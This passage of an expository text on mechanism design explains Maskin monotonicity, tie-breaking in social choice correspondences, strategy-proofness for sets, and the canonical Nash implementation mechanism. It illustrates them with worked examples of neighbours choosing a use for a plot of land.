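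The problem arises only when a consumer holds the entire stock of some good. Suppose instead that everyone holds some but not all of each good, and that consumers prefer a mixture of two bundles to the worse of the two. If some affordable bundle z became better than a consumer's current bundle, a bundle slightly closer to z would also be affordable, better and feasible, so a reversal would exist. Serrano notes that the Walrasian rule passes if every good is essential for subsistence and every consumer starts with some of each.

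Under the *constrained* Walrasian correspondence, each consumer compares only affordable bundles that do not exceed the total stock. If x is constrained Walrasian at θ, all these bundles lie in the consumer's lower contour set of x. If x does not fall in any consumer's ranking between θ and θ′, the bundles still lie in that set at θ′, so the same prices support x and the rule passes the test. In the example, 4 apples and 2 loaves remain Ana's best choice among the affordable bundles within the total stock.

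Maskin and Sjöström report that the constrained Walrasian correspondence is the smallest Maskin monotonic correspondence that contains the Walrasian one. The Lindahl correspondence, which extends Walrasian allocations to public goods by charging each consumer a personal price, also fails Maskin monotonicity, and its constrained version satisfies it.

### Rules based on objections

Many of the rules that pass accept an outcome x unless some group has an objection, meaning an alternative y that every member strictly prefers to x. For the weak Pareto rule, the group is everyone. For the core, it is any coalition that could bring about y on its own. For the individually rational rule, it is a single agent, and y is a fixed status quo. For the envy-free rule, it is one person who prefers another's bundle to their own, and y is the allocation with the two bundles exchanged. For stable matchings,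 it is a student and a school, or one of them alone who would rather be unmatched.

The same proof works for all these rules. Suppose a rule selects x at θ but not at θ′. Then some group can object to x at θ′ by proposing an outcome y, though it could not do so at θ. At least one member of the group therefore prefers y to x at θ′ but did not at θ. The proof requires every member of an objecting group to gain strictly. Mezzetti and Renou report that the strong core, where a group can object if at least one member gains and none loses, fails the test, as the strong Pareto rule does.

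Even when a rule passes the test, the planner still has to find a game that implements it. Juarez, Manasero and Oviedo (2024), in *Nash implementation in a many-to-one matching market*, note that stable matching rules are Maskin monotonic but do not satisfy no-veto power. They study the natural game, in which workers and firms report their preferences and a stable rule picks a matching that is stable under those reports. When both sides play strategically, the equilibrium outcomes are all the individually rational matchings, including unstable ones. When only the workers play strategically, the firms' choices satisfy two regularity conditions, and the rule picks the best stable matching for the firms, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable matchings.

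A rule is likely to fail if it can stop selecting an outcome because somebody has come to like that outcome more. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, study a rule that measures a policy's worth to each of two agents by the share of all policies that the agent finds no better. The rule selects the policy that makes the smaller of the two shares as large as possible. If policies lie between 0 and 1 and the agents prefer policies closer to their ideal points, 0 and 1, the rule selects 1/2. If the second agent's ideal point moves to 1/2, the rule selects 1/3, where each agent's share is 2/3. It drops 1/2, which is now the second agent's favourite and has not fallen in the first agent's ranking, because the first agent's share there is only 1/2.

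Serrano explains that King Solomon's rule of giving a baby to its true mother fails for a similar reason. Ann and Beth both claim the baby, and each ranks keeping it first. The true mother would rather see the other woman have the baby than see it cut in half, while the false one would rather see it cut. If Ann is the mother in one state and Beth in another, then from the first state to the second, giving the baby to Ann stays first in Ann's ranking and rises in Beth's, yet Solomon must now give the baby to Beth.

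| Rule | Maskin monotonic? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto, individually rational | yes | Maskin and Sjöström |
| Core, envy-free | yes | Kunimoto and Serrano |
| Stable matchings | yes | Juarez and colleagues |
| Constrained Walrasian, constrained Lindahl | yes | Kunimoto and Serrano |
| Walrasian | only if no accepted allocation lies at the boundary | Serrano |
| Strong Pareto, strong core | no, if agents may be indifferent | Mezzetti and Renou |
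| Plurality, Borda, Copeland | no, with three or more alternatives and all strict rankings | Maskin and Sjöström |
| Two-agent compromise | no | Echenique and Núñez |
| Solomon's rule | no | Serrano |

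## Whether to break ties before implementing

Settling every tie in advance, for example by taking the first acceptable outcome in alphabetical order, can produce a social choice function that fails Maskin monotonicity even when the original correspondence satisfies it. A planner might break ties this way because a function looks easier to implement than a correspondence, since it requires only one good equilibrium outcome at each state.

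### A selection that fails

Three agents choose among a, b and c, and the planner accepts the Pareto optimal outcomes.

| | At θ | At θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ranking | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| Agents 2 and 3's ranking | c, a, b | a, c, b |
| Acceptable outcomes | b, c | a, b, c |
| First in the alphabet | b | a |

At θ everyone prefers c to a, so a is unacceptable. At θ′ agents 2 and 3 like a best, so a becomes acceptable. The correspondence passes the test for these two states because no outcome drops out when the state changes from θ to θ′, and only a drops out when it changes back, when agents 2 and 3 switch to preferring c to a.

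The alphabetical selection moves from b to a. But b has not fallen in anyone's ranking, since agent 1 ranks it first in both states and agents 2 and 3 rank it last in both. Any equilibrium that leads to b at θ is therefore still an equilibrium at θ′. A function, unlike a set, can only take on a new outcome by dropping its current one. The equilibrium at b is therefore acceptable to a planner who accepts the whole set, which still contains b, but a planner who chose the selection cannot implement it, because she now wants only a.

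The planner could make six selections over these two states, and three pass: b in both states, c in both states, and c in the first and a in the second. Choosing b in both always gives agent 1 their favourite, and choosing c and then a always gives agents 2 and 3 theirs. Choosing c in both is a compromise, but it passes only because the example has two states.

### Strict preferences leave only dictators

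Muller and Satterthwaite (1977), in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, proved that when agents are never indifferent and every strict ranking is possible, a social choice function is Maskin monotonic exactly when it is *strategy-proof*. A function is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by reporting a false ranking to a planner who applies the function to the reports. Klaus and Bochet (2013), in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, give a short proof of each direction.

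- Suppose a monotonic function chooses x when an agent tells the truth and y when the agent lies, and the agent prefers y to x. Take the true ranking and move y to the top. Since y was already above x, x has not fallen compared with the truth, so the function must still choose x. Since y is now on top, it has not fallen compared with the lie, so the function must choose y. It cannot choose both.
- Suppose a strategy-proof function switches from x to y when one agent's ranking changes, although x has not fallen for that agent. The agent must have ranked y below x at first, or they could have gained by reporting the new ranking. Since x has not fallen, y is still below x, so the agent can now gain by reporting the old ranking. If several rankings change, the argument applies to one agent at a time.

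The first half depends on the function choosing a single outcome, since a correspondence could accept both x and y.

Few functions are strategy-proof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s states that with at least three outcomes and all strict rankings possible, a strategy-proof function that can reach every outcome is a dictatorship, which always chooses one particular agent's favourite. *Maximal Domains for Strategy-proof or Maskin monotonic Choice Rules* (Bochet and Storcken, 2008) gives the matching result for monotonicity, that any Maskin monotonic function is dictatorial if it is unanimous, meaning that it chooses an outcome whenever everybody ranks it first.

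The case of two agents and three outcomes shows how one agent acquires all the power. Here (abc, bac) denotes the state in which agent 1 ranks a above b above c and agent 2 ranks b above a above c.

1. The function never chooses x if both agents prefer some y. Otherwise, move y to the top of both rankings. x has not fallen, so it remains the choice, but unanimity requires y.
2. At (abc, bac) the function therefore chooses a or b. Suppose it chooses a. (If it chooses b, swap the agents and the letters a and b.)
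3. At (abc, bca) it cannot choose c, because both agents prefer b. It cannot choose b either, because b would not fall on the way back to (abc, bac), where the choice is a. So it chooses a, although agent 2 ranks a last.
4. Compared with that state, a cannot have fallen in any state where agent 1 ranks it first. The function therefore chooses a in all of them.
5. At (cab, bca) both agents prefer c to a. If the function chose b, it would also choose b at (acb, bca), since agent 1 ranks b last in both states. Step 4 rules that out, so it chooses c. Since c does not fall, it also chooses c at (cba, bca).
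6. At (cba, bac) both agents prefer b to a. If the function chose b, it would also choose b at (cba, bca), which contradicts step 5. So it chooses c, although agent 2 ranks c last, and it must then choose c whenever agent 1 ranks c first. Exchanging the letters b and c in steps 5 and 6 proves the same for b.

This means that the town official who accepts every weakly Pareto optimal use of the plot can implement a selection in Nash equilibrium only if one neighbour always gets their way. With three neighbours, she can implement the whole correspondence, including its ties. If she insists on a function, Nash equilibrium also gives her no advantage over dominant strategies, although it assumes that the neighbours know one another's preferences. Klaus and Bochet credit Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) with showing that monotonic functions are strategy-proof on other sufficiently rich sets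 of preferences too.

Bochet and Storcken find that with three outcomes, excluding a single ranking for a single agent is enough for the result to fail. Suppose Ana always ranks the playground second when she ranks the orchard first. Consider a function that lets Ben choose between these two uses when Ana ranks the orchard first, and otherwise gives Ana her favourite. If Ben picks the playground, Ana gets her second choice, and no lie will get her the orchard. The function is therefore strategy-proof, efficient and not dictatorial. If Ana could also rank the uses orchard, car park, playground, she would pretend to like the car park best whenever Ben preferred the playground to the orchard, and the function would no longer be strategy-proof.

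Other restrictions are more natural. Suppose neighbours are choosing where on their street to put a bus stop, and each likes a location less the further it lies to either side of their favourite spot. With an odd number of neighbours, choosing the median favourite spot is strategy-proof, so a planner with this kind of problem has a good way to break ties in advance.

### Indifference leaves only constant functions

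If agents may be indifferent, even dictatorship is not Maskin monotonic. Saijo proves in *On constant Maskin monotonic social choice functions* (1987) that on an unrestricted domain a function is Maskin monotonic only if it chooses the same outcome at every state.

If the possible states include one in which everyone is indifferent between all outcomes, a monotonic function must be constant. Suppose it chooses x at one state and y at another. Neither outcome falls relative to any other when the agents become indifferent between everything, so the function must choose both at that state, which is possible only if x and y are the same. A monotonic correspondence only has to accept, at that state, every outcome it accepts anywhere. The weak Pareto correspondence does this because it accepts all outcomes there.

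A dictatorship can fail Maskin monotonicity even when the dictator is only partly indifferent. Suppose Ana decides, and she comes to like the orchard and the playground equally. If the official now builds the orchard, this violates monotonicity, because the playground was the choice when Ana preferred it and has not fallen in her ranking since. If the official builds the playground, the same argument applies to the orchard. Ana has no reason to lie, since she does not mind how the official breaks her ties. So a strategy-proof function need not be Maskin monotonic when agents may be indifferent. Klaus and Bochet give an example of this kind in which one agent decides between two locations.

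Saijo's theorem requires a condition called dual dominance, which all functions on unrestricted domains satisfy. A function that picks Walrasian allocations in an exchange economy need not satisfy it, so insisting on a function is less restrictive in economic problems than in elections.

### Four ways of breaking ties

A fixed order, such as the alphabet, treats all agents alike but favours some outcomes. Relabelling the outcomes in the three-agent example gives a counterexample for any other fixed order. Breaking ties this way is still safe if the planner knows that few states are possible and finds no failure among them. That is why the official can always choose the orchard in both of her first two states.

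The planner could also let a designated agent choose from the acceptable set. With strict preferences, any agent's favourite is Pareto optimal, so under the Pareto rule the designated agent becomes a dictator. Under a more demanding rule the designated agent has less power, but the selection can fail the test. Suppose Ana and Ben can leave the plot empty, and the official accepts an efficient use only if neither would rather leave the plot empty. Ana ranks the options orchard, playground, empty. Ben ranks them playground, empty, orchard, so only the playground is acceptable. If Ben moves the orchard above the empty plot, the orchard becomes acceptable too, and Ana picks it. The playground is no longer selected, although it has not fallen in either agent's ranking.

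In a third method, the planner holds an even lottery over the acceptable set and treats the lottery as one stochastic outcome. In the three-agent example, she chooses b or c with equal probability at θ, and a, b or c with equal probability at θ′. The table shows the expected utility of the relevant options for agents 2 and 3, assuming each agent gets utility 2 from their first choice, 1 from the second and 0 from the last.

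| Option | Utility at θ | Utility at θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of b or c (chosen at θ) | 1 | 0.5 |
| a for certain | 1 | 2 |
| Equal chance of a, b or c (chosen at θ′) | 1 | 1 |
| c for certain | 2 | 1 |

At θ, a is no better than the chosen lottery, but at θ′ a is better, which justifies dropping that lottery at θ′. At θ′, c is no better than the three-way lottery, but at θ c is better, which justifies dropping the three-way lottery at θ. The lottery selection therefore passes the test in both directions, although the alphabetical selection failed it. The dictatorship theorem does not apply, because it requires every ranking of the available outcomes to be possible, and under expected utility nobody can rank a coin toss between b and c above both b and c.

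The lottery also has drawbacks. It is still a function, so it must be constant if total indifference is possible. It may also be inefficient before the draw. If the second choice is worth 1.5 to everyone instead of 1, all three agents at θ′ value c at 1.5 and the three-way lottery at about 1.17, so they would all prefer c to the draw.

The lottery is not strategy-proof either. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that if a rule uses agents' reported rankings to set the probability of each outcome, and is unanimous and strategy-proof, then it is a random dictatorship, which draws an agent with fixed probabilities and implements that agent's favourite outcome. The even lottery is not a random dictatorship, because at θ′ it gives c a one-third chance although c is nobody's favourite. So at some state an agent can gain by lying, and a planner who uses the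 lottery has to rely on an equilibrium in which agents know one another's preferences.

Finally, she can leave the ties in the rule and implement the correspondence, giving up control over which acceptable outcome the agents reach. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* proves that this is possible under Maskin monotonicity alone, with a finite mechanism that can also impose payments. Every acceptable outcome comes from a pure Nash equilibrium. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which agents may condition their messages on signals from a shared random source, such as a mediator's private advice. Every message profile that occurs with positive probability in such an equilibrium leads to an acceptable outcome. No payments are made in any of these equilibria.

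### Comparing sets when agents report their rankings

If the agents don't know one another's preferences, the planner may want truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy. She could ask for rankings, apply the correspondence to them, and leave the choice within the resulting set for later. Whether an agent gains by lying then depends on how that agent compares sets, which a ranking of single outcomes does not settle. For example, if Ana ranks the orchard first, the playground second and the car park third, she might prefer {playground} to {orchard, car park} or the other way round.

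Three comparisons matter most in this literature. Nehring (2000), in *Monotonicity implies generalized strategy-proofness for correspondences*, counts a lie as profitable only if every outcome in the new set is strictly better than every outcome in the old one. Kelly, in a paper of 1977, proposed a slightly broader test, under which every new outcome must be at least as good as every old one, and at least one must be strictly better than some old one. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, count a lie as profitable if it would please an extreme optimist, who looks only at the best member of each set, or an extreme pessimist, who looks only at the worst. For Ana, they give these answers:

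| Set if Ana is honest | Set if she lies | Nehring | Kelly | Duggan and Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| playground | orchard | gain | gain | gain |
| playground | orchard, playground | no gain | gain | gain |
| playground | orchard, car park | no gain | no gain | gain |
| orchard, car park | playground | no gain | no gain | gain |

A rule is strategy-proof in a given sense if no one can gain in that sense by lying. Nehring's version is therefore the easiest to satisfy, and Duggan and Schwartz's is the hardest.

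Nehring proves that every Maskin monotonic correspondence is strategy-proof in the weakest sense if preferences are strict and any ranking that lies between two possible rankings is also possible. The proof turns the agent's false ranking into the true one from the top down, first moving the true favourite into first place, then the true second choice into second place, and so on.

1. Each step lifts one outcome. If the agent undid the step, no other outcome would fall, so by monotonicity any other outcome in the new set was already in the old one. A step can therefore add only the outcome that it lifts.
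2. Let w be the worst outcome in the set that the lie produces, judged by the true ranking, and suppose it has true rank k. After k steps, the set contains only outcomes from the true top k.
3. The remaining steps rearrange only the places below k. None of the outcomes now in the set falls, so they all stay.
4. When the ranking has become the true one, the set therefore contains an outcome at least as good as w. Some outcome that honesty allows is as good as some outcome that the lie allows, so the lie is not a certain gain.

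The requirement on intermediate rankings matters. Nehring considers a rule for four agents that rejects an outcome if at least three of them prefer the same alternative to it. Agents 2, 3 and 4 rank the four outcomes abcd, bcda and cdab, from best to worst. If agent 1 truthfully reports dacb, the rule accepts only c, but if agent 1 reports adbc, it accepts only a, which agent 1 prefers. If agent 1 reports dabc, which lies between these two rankings, the rule accepts nothing. So the rule can be non-empty, monotonic and open to manipulation on a smaller set of rankings only if that set excludes dabc. The constrained Walrasian correspondence is another exception. It is monotonic on its economic domain, but an agent can sometimes gain by lying.

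The theorem explains why implementable rules often select large sets of outcomes. On a rich domain, a Nash implementable correspondence must be strategy-proof wherever it accepts a single outcome, which is a severe requirement. Nehring cites Sen (1995), which found that monotonic correspondences on the universal domain return several outcomes at a non-negligible share of preference profiles, however many agents there are. A large electorate therefore does not make ties under these rules rare.

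Under Duggan and Schwartz's broader notion of gain, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem returns. They assume at least three outcomes and strict rankings, and show that no correspondence satisfies all of the following conditions:

- no agent can ever gain by lying, in the optimist's or the pessimist's sense;
- every outcome belongs to the accepted set at some state;
- no agent's favourite is always the only accepted outcome;
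- if all agents but one share the same ranking, and the remaining agent either agrees with them or only swaps their first two outcomes, the rule accepts a single outcome.

Earlier theorems assumed that all agents assign the same probabilities to the members of a tied set. Duggan and Schwartz drop this assumption because agents often disagree about how a tie will end, as voters did in 1824 when the US House of Representatives settled a presidential election. The optimist and the pessimist follow from their definition of manipulation, which requires that, for any beliefs giving every member of a set some chance, some utilities consistent with the agent's ranking make lying beneficial.

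The last condition matters more than it seems to. Duggan and Schwartz write that with more than two agents they can imagine no objection to it, but the official's rule violates it in her first situation. Ana and Carla rank the uses orchard, playground, car park, and Ben swaps the first two. Both the orchard and the playground are therefore efficient, and an official who wants only efficiency has no ground for rejecting either. The theorem fails without the condition because, as Duggan and Schwartz note, a rule that accepts the favourites of two fixed agents satisfies the other three.

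### Rules that resist certain gains

Kelly's comparison allows more correspondences to be strategy-proof. Brandt (2015), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, proves that a correspondence is strategy-proof in Kelly's sense if the set of accepted outcomes never changes when an agent moves an unaccepted outcome down in their ranking. Brandt calls this condition set-monotonicity, but it differs from Mezzetti and Renou's condition of the same name. The theorem assumes strict preferences and the same rich domain as Nehring's.

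The proof is similar to the one for functions. Suppose a lie brings a gain in Kelly's sense, and let w again be the worst outcome in the set after the lie. A third ranking puts w and everything the agent truly prefers to w on top, in the order of the lie, and everything else below, in the true order. No accepted outcome falls behind another when the agent switches from the truth to this ranking, or from the lie to it. Under Brandt's condition, the set chosen under this ranking must therefore equal both the honest set and the set after the lie, which contradicts the gain.

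When all strict rankings are possible, every Condorcet extension fails Maskin monotonicity, but some satisfy Brandt's condition. One example is the rule that accepts only the Condorcet winner, or every outcome if there is none. In the cycle among Ana, Ben and Carla, Ana can make the car park the Condorcet winner by moving it above the playground. The rule then drops the orchard, which violates Maskin's condition. Brandt's condition permits this because the playground, which Ana moved down, was an accepted outcome. If Ana's original ranking is her true one, she does not gain from the change, because the car park is her last choice.

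The *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members all beat every outcome outside it in majority votes, also passes. Plurality, Borda and Copeland fail even Kelly's test. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) proves a related result for rules that return lotteries. If such a rule uses only pairwise majority comparisons and satisfies a weak form of strategy-proofness, the lottery cannot change when a voter ranks a zero-probability outcome lower.

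Kelly's notion is easy to satisfy partly because it leaves many sets incomparable. Brandt points out that a rule passes automatically if its sets always contain more than half of the outcomes plus one, since any two such sets overlap too much for either to be a certain improvement. The positive results also depend on strict preferences. If voters can be indifferent between outcomes and there are at least three, no Condorcet extension is strategy-proof in Kelly's sense. In Brandt's proof, a voter who dislikes one outcome and is indifferent between all the others can remove the disliked outcome without risk.

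### Ties that a lottery resolves later

If agents know that a lottery will pick the winner from the accepted set, they can compare any two sets by expected utility. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) study this case in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*. Each agent gives every outcome a positive weight, which represents the outcome's chance of being picked in the final step. When the rule accepts a set, the agent rescales the weights of the outcomes in that set so that they add up to 1. The rule may also choose the set at random.

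If agents may place any positive weights on the members of a tied set, every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is a random dictatorship and never returns a tie. If every member of the set is equally likely, some rules that return ties are also unanimous and strategy-proof. With up to three agents, the unanimous and strategy-proof rules are the *random bi-dictatorships*, which draw a pair of agents, possibly the same agent twice, and accept the favourites of both.

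The weights can determine whether Ana reports her favourite honestly. Suppose the rule accepts Ana's and Ben's favourites, and Ben's favourite is the car park. Ana values the orchard at 1, the playground at 0.9 and the car park at 0. If the two accepted outcomes are equally likely to be chosen, she expects 0.5 from honesty and 0.45 from naming the playground. Now suppose she gives the orchard a weight of 0.2, the playground 0.5 and the car park 0.3. If she is honest, the orchard wins with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so she expects 0.4. If she names the playground, she expects about 0.56, because it wins with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. She therefore does better by lying, since the playground is more likely than the orchard to win the tie-break.

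With four or more agents and exactly three outcomes, Karmokar and colleagues find additional rules in which an outcome's probability depends on which group of agents ranks it first. These rules are not mixtures of strategy-proof rules that choose their sets without randomizing. With four or more outcomes, only the random bi-dictatorships remain. If each neighbour is equally likely to enter the draw, such a rule treats them all alike. But the winner is always somebody's favourite, so an efficient compromise that everyone ranks second can never win.

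## Building a mechanism in which every accepted outcome is an equilibrium

An official who keeps the ties in her rule can rely on Maskin's theorem that, with at least three agents, any rule satisfying monotonicity and no-veto power can be fully implemented. According to Maskin and Sjöström, the 1977 version of the theorem lacked a complete proof, and Williams, Repullo and Saijo supplied rigorous ones in the 1980s. The proof constructs a single game, the canonical mechanism, that works for every rule meeting these conditions.

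No-veto power requires F to accept any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank top. This is often easy to satisfy. The weak Pareto correspondence always satisfies it, because if even one person ranks an outcome top, no alternative is better for everyone. In an exchange economy with three or more people who always want more goods, the condition holds trivially, because each person's favourite allocation gives them everything, so no two people share a favourite. Monotonic rules that violate it, such as the stable matching rules, need a more careful construction.

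### Agreement, one dissenter and the integer game

Each of the n agents announces a state, an outcome and an integer from 1 to n. The planner then applies whichever of these rules fits:

- Agreement: if everyone announces the same state θ and the same outcome x, and x belongs to F(θ), she carries out x.
- One dissenter: if all but one agent announce the same θ and x, and x belongs to F(θ), she checks the dissenter's outcome against θ. If the dissenter would find it no better than x at θ, she carries it out. Otherwise she carries out x.
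- Integer game: in every other case she adds up the integers and divides by n. The remainder is the number of the agent whose announced outcome she carries out, with a remainder of zero standing for agent n.

An agent who knows the others' integers can always choose one that wins the integer game.

In the official's first state, θ, Ana and Carla rank the uses orchard, playground, car park, and Ben ranks them playground, orchard, car park. Under the majority scheme, none of them could alone undo a unanimous false report of θ′. In the canonical mechanism, Ben can. Suppose all three announce θ′ and the car park. The car park is Ben's favourite at θ′, so according to the others' reports he likes no other use better, and the official grants whatever use he names. He names the playground, which he prefers at θ. If θ′ had been the true state, he would have had no reason to dissent, because he would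 already have been getting his favourite.

When everyone agrees on θ and x, the outcomes that agent i can bring about are exactly those in L_i(x, θ). If this agreement is an equilibrium at the true state θ*, then each L_i(x, θ) lies inside L_i(x, θ*). Since x belongs to F(θ), Maskin monotonicity implies that x also belongs to F(θ*), so the outcome is acceptable even if the agents lied about the state. Conversely, if x belongs to F(θ*), it is an equilibrium for everyone to announce θ* and x, because no agent can get anything better than x by announcing something else. This half of the proof uses neither condition.

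When there is one dissenter, each of the other agents can change their announcement to start the integer game and win it. They will do so unless they already have their favourite outcome. So in equilibrium, every agent except the dissenter ranks the outcome top, and it is acceptable by no-veto power.

Without this condition, the mechanism can have an unwanted equilibrium. Suppose that Ana and Carla announce θ and the orchard, and Ben names the car park. The official builds the car park, because Ben likes it less than the orchard at θ. Now suppose the true state is a third one, in which Ana and Carla rank the car park first, while Ben ranks the playground first, the car park second and the orchard last. Ana and Carla have their favourite, and Ben prefers the car park to the orchard, the only other use he can reach, so this is an equilibrium. It is unwanted if the official's rule lets Ben veto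 the car park in that state.

If the agents are already playing the integer game, any one of them can win it. An equilibrium outcome must therefore be the top choice of all n agents, so no-veto power again implies that it is acceptable.

The dissenter rule must require x to be F-optimal. Maskin and Sjöström's statement of the mechanism includes this requirement only in the agreement rule, which allows a bad equilibrium. If θ is the true state and all three neighbours announce θ and the car park, a dissenter could get only outcomes they like no better than the car park at θ, and the car park is the only such outcome. With the requirement in the dissenter rule too, a dissenter enters the integer game and can win an orchard.

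Two agents are too few for this construction, because neither can be singled out as the dissenter.

### What a set adds to the messages

With a correspondence, the agents must choose a member of F(θ) as well as agree on the state, which would be enough for a social choice function because the state determines the outcome. Each member of F(θ) has its own truthful equilibrium. At θ, for example, the neighbours all announce the orchard in one equilibrium and the playground in another.

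A dissenter also uses the announced outcome to tell the planner what they want instead. The planner therefore cannot restrict announcements to outcomes that she accepts in at least one state, as the energy authority example showed with nuclear power.

The playground equilibrium at θ is weaker than the orchard equilibrium. If Ana alone deviates, she can get only the car park. If Ana and Carla both switch to the orchard, Ben becomes the dissenter, and the official builds the orchard because Ben likes the playground better. The playground equilibrium therefore holds only if Ana and Carla each expect the other to name the playground.

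The messages can be shorter than complete states. In *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin–Williams Theorem*, each agent announces only their own preferences, one neighbour's preferences, an alternative and an integer. With ten agents, each agent describes two rankings instead of ten. The planner can still compare reports because two agents report each ranking.

### When truthful agents name different outcomes

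Suppose all agents report the true state but disagree about which accepted outcome to name. With three neighbours at θ, a two-to-one split still gives an accepted outcome in equilibrium. If Ana and Carla name the orchard and Ben names the playground, the dissenter rule gives the orchard, and nobody can gain by changing their message.

With a fourth neighbour, Dan, who shares Ben's ranking, the neighbours can split two against two, and the integer game begins because no three of them agree. The winner's outcome is still acceptable, since everyone named an acceptable use. But each neighbour can win by changing their integer, and they want different uses, so the split is not an equilibrium. Under other rules the result may be unacceptable, because an agent who expects an integer game has reason to name their overall favourite, even if the planner does not accept it.

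Larger groups are more likely to have this problem. If four agents each toss a coin between two accepted outcomes, they enter the integer game with probability 6/16. With ten agents the probability is about 98 per cent, because at least nine must name the same outcome to avoid it. A planner with a social choice function avoids this problem, since truthful agents have only one outcome to name.

One reply is that Nash equilibrium already assumes that agents predict one another correctly. This assumption is more demanding when there are several truthful equilibria, because being honest no longer determines what an agent should say. Sometimes one equilibrium stands out, as in a game in Maskin's *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* where one equilibrium pays both players 9 and another pays both 1. Maskin expects the players to choose the better one. He contrasts this game with the Battle of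 the Sexes, in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. Efficient rules usually produce the second kind of problem, because if nobody is ever indifferent between outcomes, no efficient outcome is better for everyone than another.

Talking beforehand does not always help the agents. In another of Maskin's games, each player benefits if the other plays a certain strategy, whatever they play themselves, so a promise to cooperate is not believable. The neighbours' promises are more credible, because Ben wants to name the playground if the others will. But Ana and Carla can promise just as credibly to name the orchard, so the neighbours still have to agree on which promise to follow.

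The official can instead suggest a convention, such as naming the first acceptable use in the alphabet. Unlike the alphabetical selection, the convention does not have to be Maskin monotonic, because the mechanism implements the whole correspondence. Following the convention is an equilibrium at every state, and if the agents reach a different equilibrium, its outcome is still acceptable. However, by suggesting a convention she influences a choice that full implementation was meant to leave to the neighbours.

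### The objection to integer games

In the most common version of the integer game, each agent announces a positive integer, and whoever announces the highest chooses the outcome. If agents want different outcomes, there is no equilibrium, since a loser can always name a larger number. The proof therefore excludes bad outcomes by placing them in a part of the game that has no equilibrium, which leaves open what agents would do there.

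Jackson criticised such constructions in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) and proposed using only *bounded* mechanisms. A message is dominated if another message is never worse for the agent and is sometimes better. In a bounded mechanism, every dominated message is dominated by an undominated one. This rules out endless chains in which each message is dominated only by later ones. Every finite mechanism is bounded.

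The canonical mechanism above uses a finite version, the modulo game, which has a different weakness. If every agent picks each integer with equal probability, everyone is equally likely to win whatever integer they choose, so nobody gains by choosing another. This can create unwanted mixed equilibria, and Maskin's proof covers only pure ones.

Maskin and Sjöström reply that the canonical mechanism is meant to establish which rules are implementable, not to be realistic, and that a planner with a particular rule should look for something simpler. They cite market mechanisms in which each agent proposes prices and quantities, and the Nash equilibrium outcomes are exactly the Walrasian allocations, even when there are several. Out of equilibrium, early versions could allocate more goods than existed, but later ones for the constrained Walrasian rule avoid this.

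Simpler mechanisms are not always available, however. Jackson gives an example with two agents and a social choice function that is Maskin monotonic.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ranking | a, b, then c and d tied | a, b, then c and d tied |
| Agent 2's ranking | a, b, d, c | b, a, then c and d tied |
| Planner wants | a | c |

Any finite mechanism that implements this function in pure equilibrium also has a mixed equilibrium in state 2 that sometimes produces a or b, although the planner wants c. To show this, we remove every message that leads only to c or d, whatever the other agent does. Some messages remain, because an equilibrium in state 1 leads to a. A finite game always has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, so the reduced game has one in state 2. This equilibrium must sometimes lead to a or b, since agent 2 could otherwise gain by switching to a message that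 does. It is also an equilibrium of the full mechanism, because both agents like c and d least, so neither gains by switching to a removed message.

The example is contrived, because the planner wants an outcome that both agents rank last. But it shows that Maskin monotonicity is not enough for implementation by a finite mechanism when mixed equilibria are taken into account, unless the planner has further tools.

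### Replacing the integers with lotteries and fines

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, let the planner use lotteries and payments. Each agent's utility is their expected value for the lottery plus any money they receive. With finitely many states and at least two agents, they prove that a finite mechanism implements a social choice function f in mixed Nash equilibrium exactly when f is Maskin monotonic. Nobody makes or receives a payment in equilibrium.

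In their mechanism, each agent submits a *self-report*, which gives only their own preferences, and a *state report*, which gives everyone's. Agents announce no integers. The planner draws two agents at random and compares the first agent's state report with both of the second agent's reports. If the two state reports match and the second agent does not object through the self-report, the planner carries out the outcome that f assigns to the reported state.

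Suppose Ana reports a state θ̃, and Ben's self-report implies that he strictly prefers some outcome y to f(θ̃), although he would find y no better if θ̃ were true. This preference reversal counts as an objection, so the planner carries out y with high probability. With the remaining small probability, she uses a lottery that depends on the self-reports. Chen and colleagues construct these lotteries so that every agent strictly prefers the one designed for their true preferences. The planner also uses the lotteries when state reports differ.

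The mechanism uses fines to discourage misreporting of the state. If Ana's and Ben's state reports disagree about Ben's preferences, Ben pays a fine. Ana then also pays a fine if her report conflicts with Ben's self-report, but receives money if it matches. Each payment is larger than anything an agent could gain from a change of outcome.

The proof then works as follows:

1. If Ben's self-report is certain to be true, everyone describes Ben truthfully in their state reports, because the payments reward it.
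2. In equilibrium all state reports name the same state. If they could differ, the lotteries would give agents a strict reason to make truthful self-reports, and the fines would then bring the state reports into line.
3. Nobody objects to the common state. An objection would bring the lotteries into play for everyone, so all self-reports would be true, and by step 1 the common state would be the true one. But a truthful self-report cannot raise an objection to the true state.
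4. If f prescribed a different outcome at the true state, Maskin monotonicity would give someone a reason to object. So the outcome is the right one.

The lotteries thus do the work of the integers, but agents have a best message when things go wrong, namely the truth.

Large fines may be hard to enforce. With three or more agents, Chen and colleagues can make the payments as small as they like, provided that the necessary preference reversals exist among lotteries without money. They use a technique of Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in which each agent reports the state many times and each round determines the outcome with a small probability. If no agent values one outcome more than 100 above another, and each of 1,000 rounds is equally likely to determine the outcome, a lie in one round can gain an agent at most 0.1. A fine slightly above 0.1 for being the first to depart from one's earlier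 report is then enough to discourage the lie.

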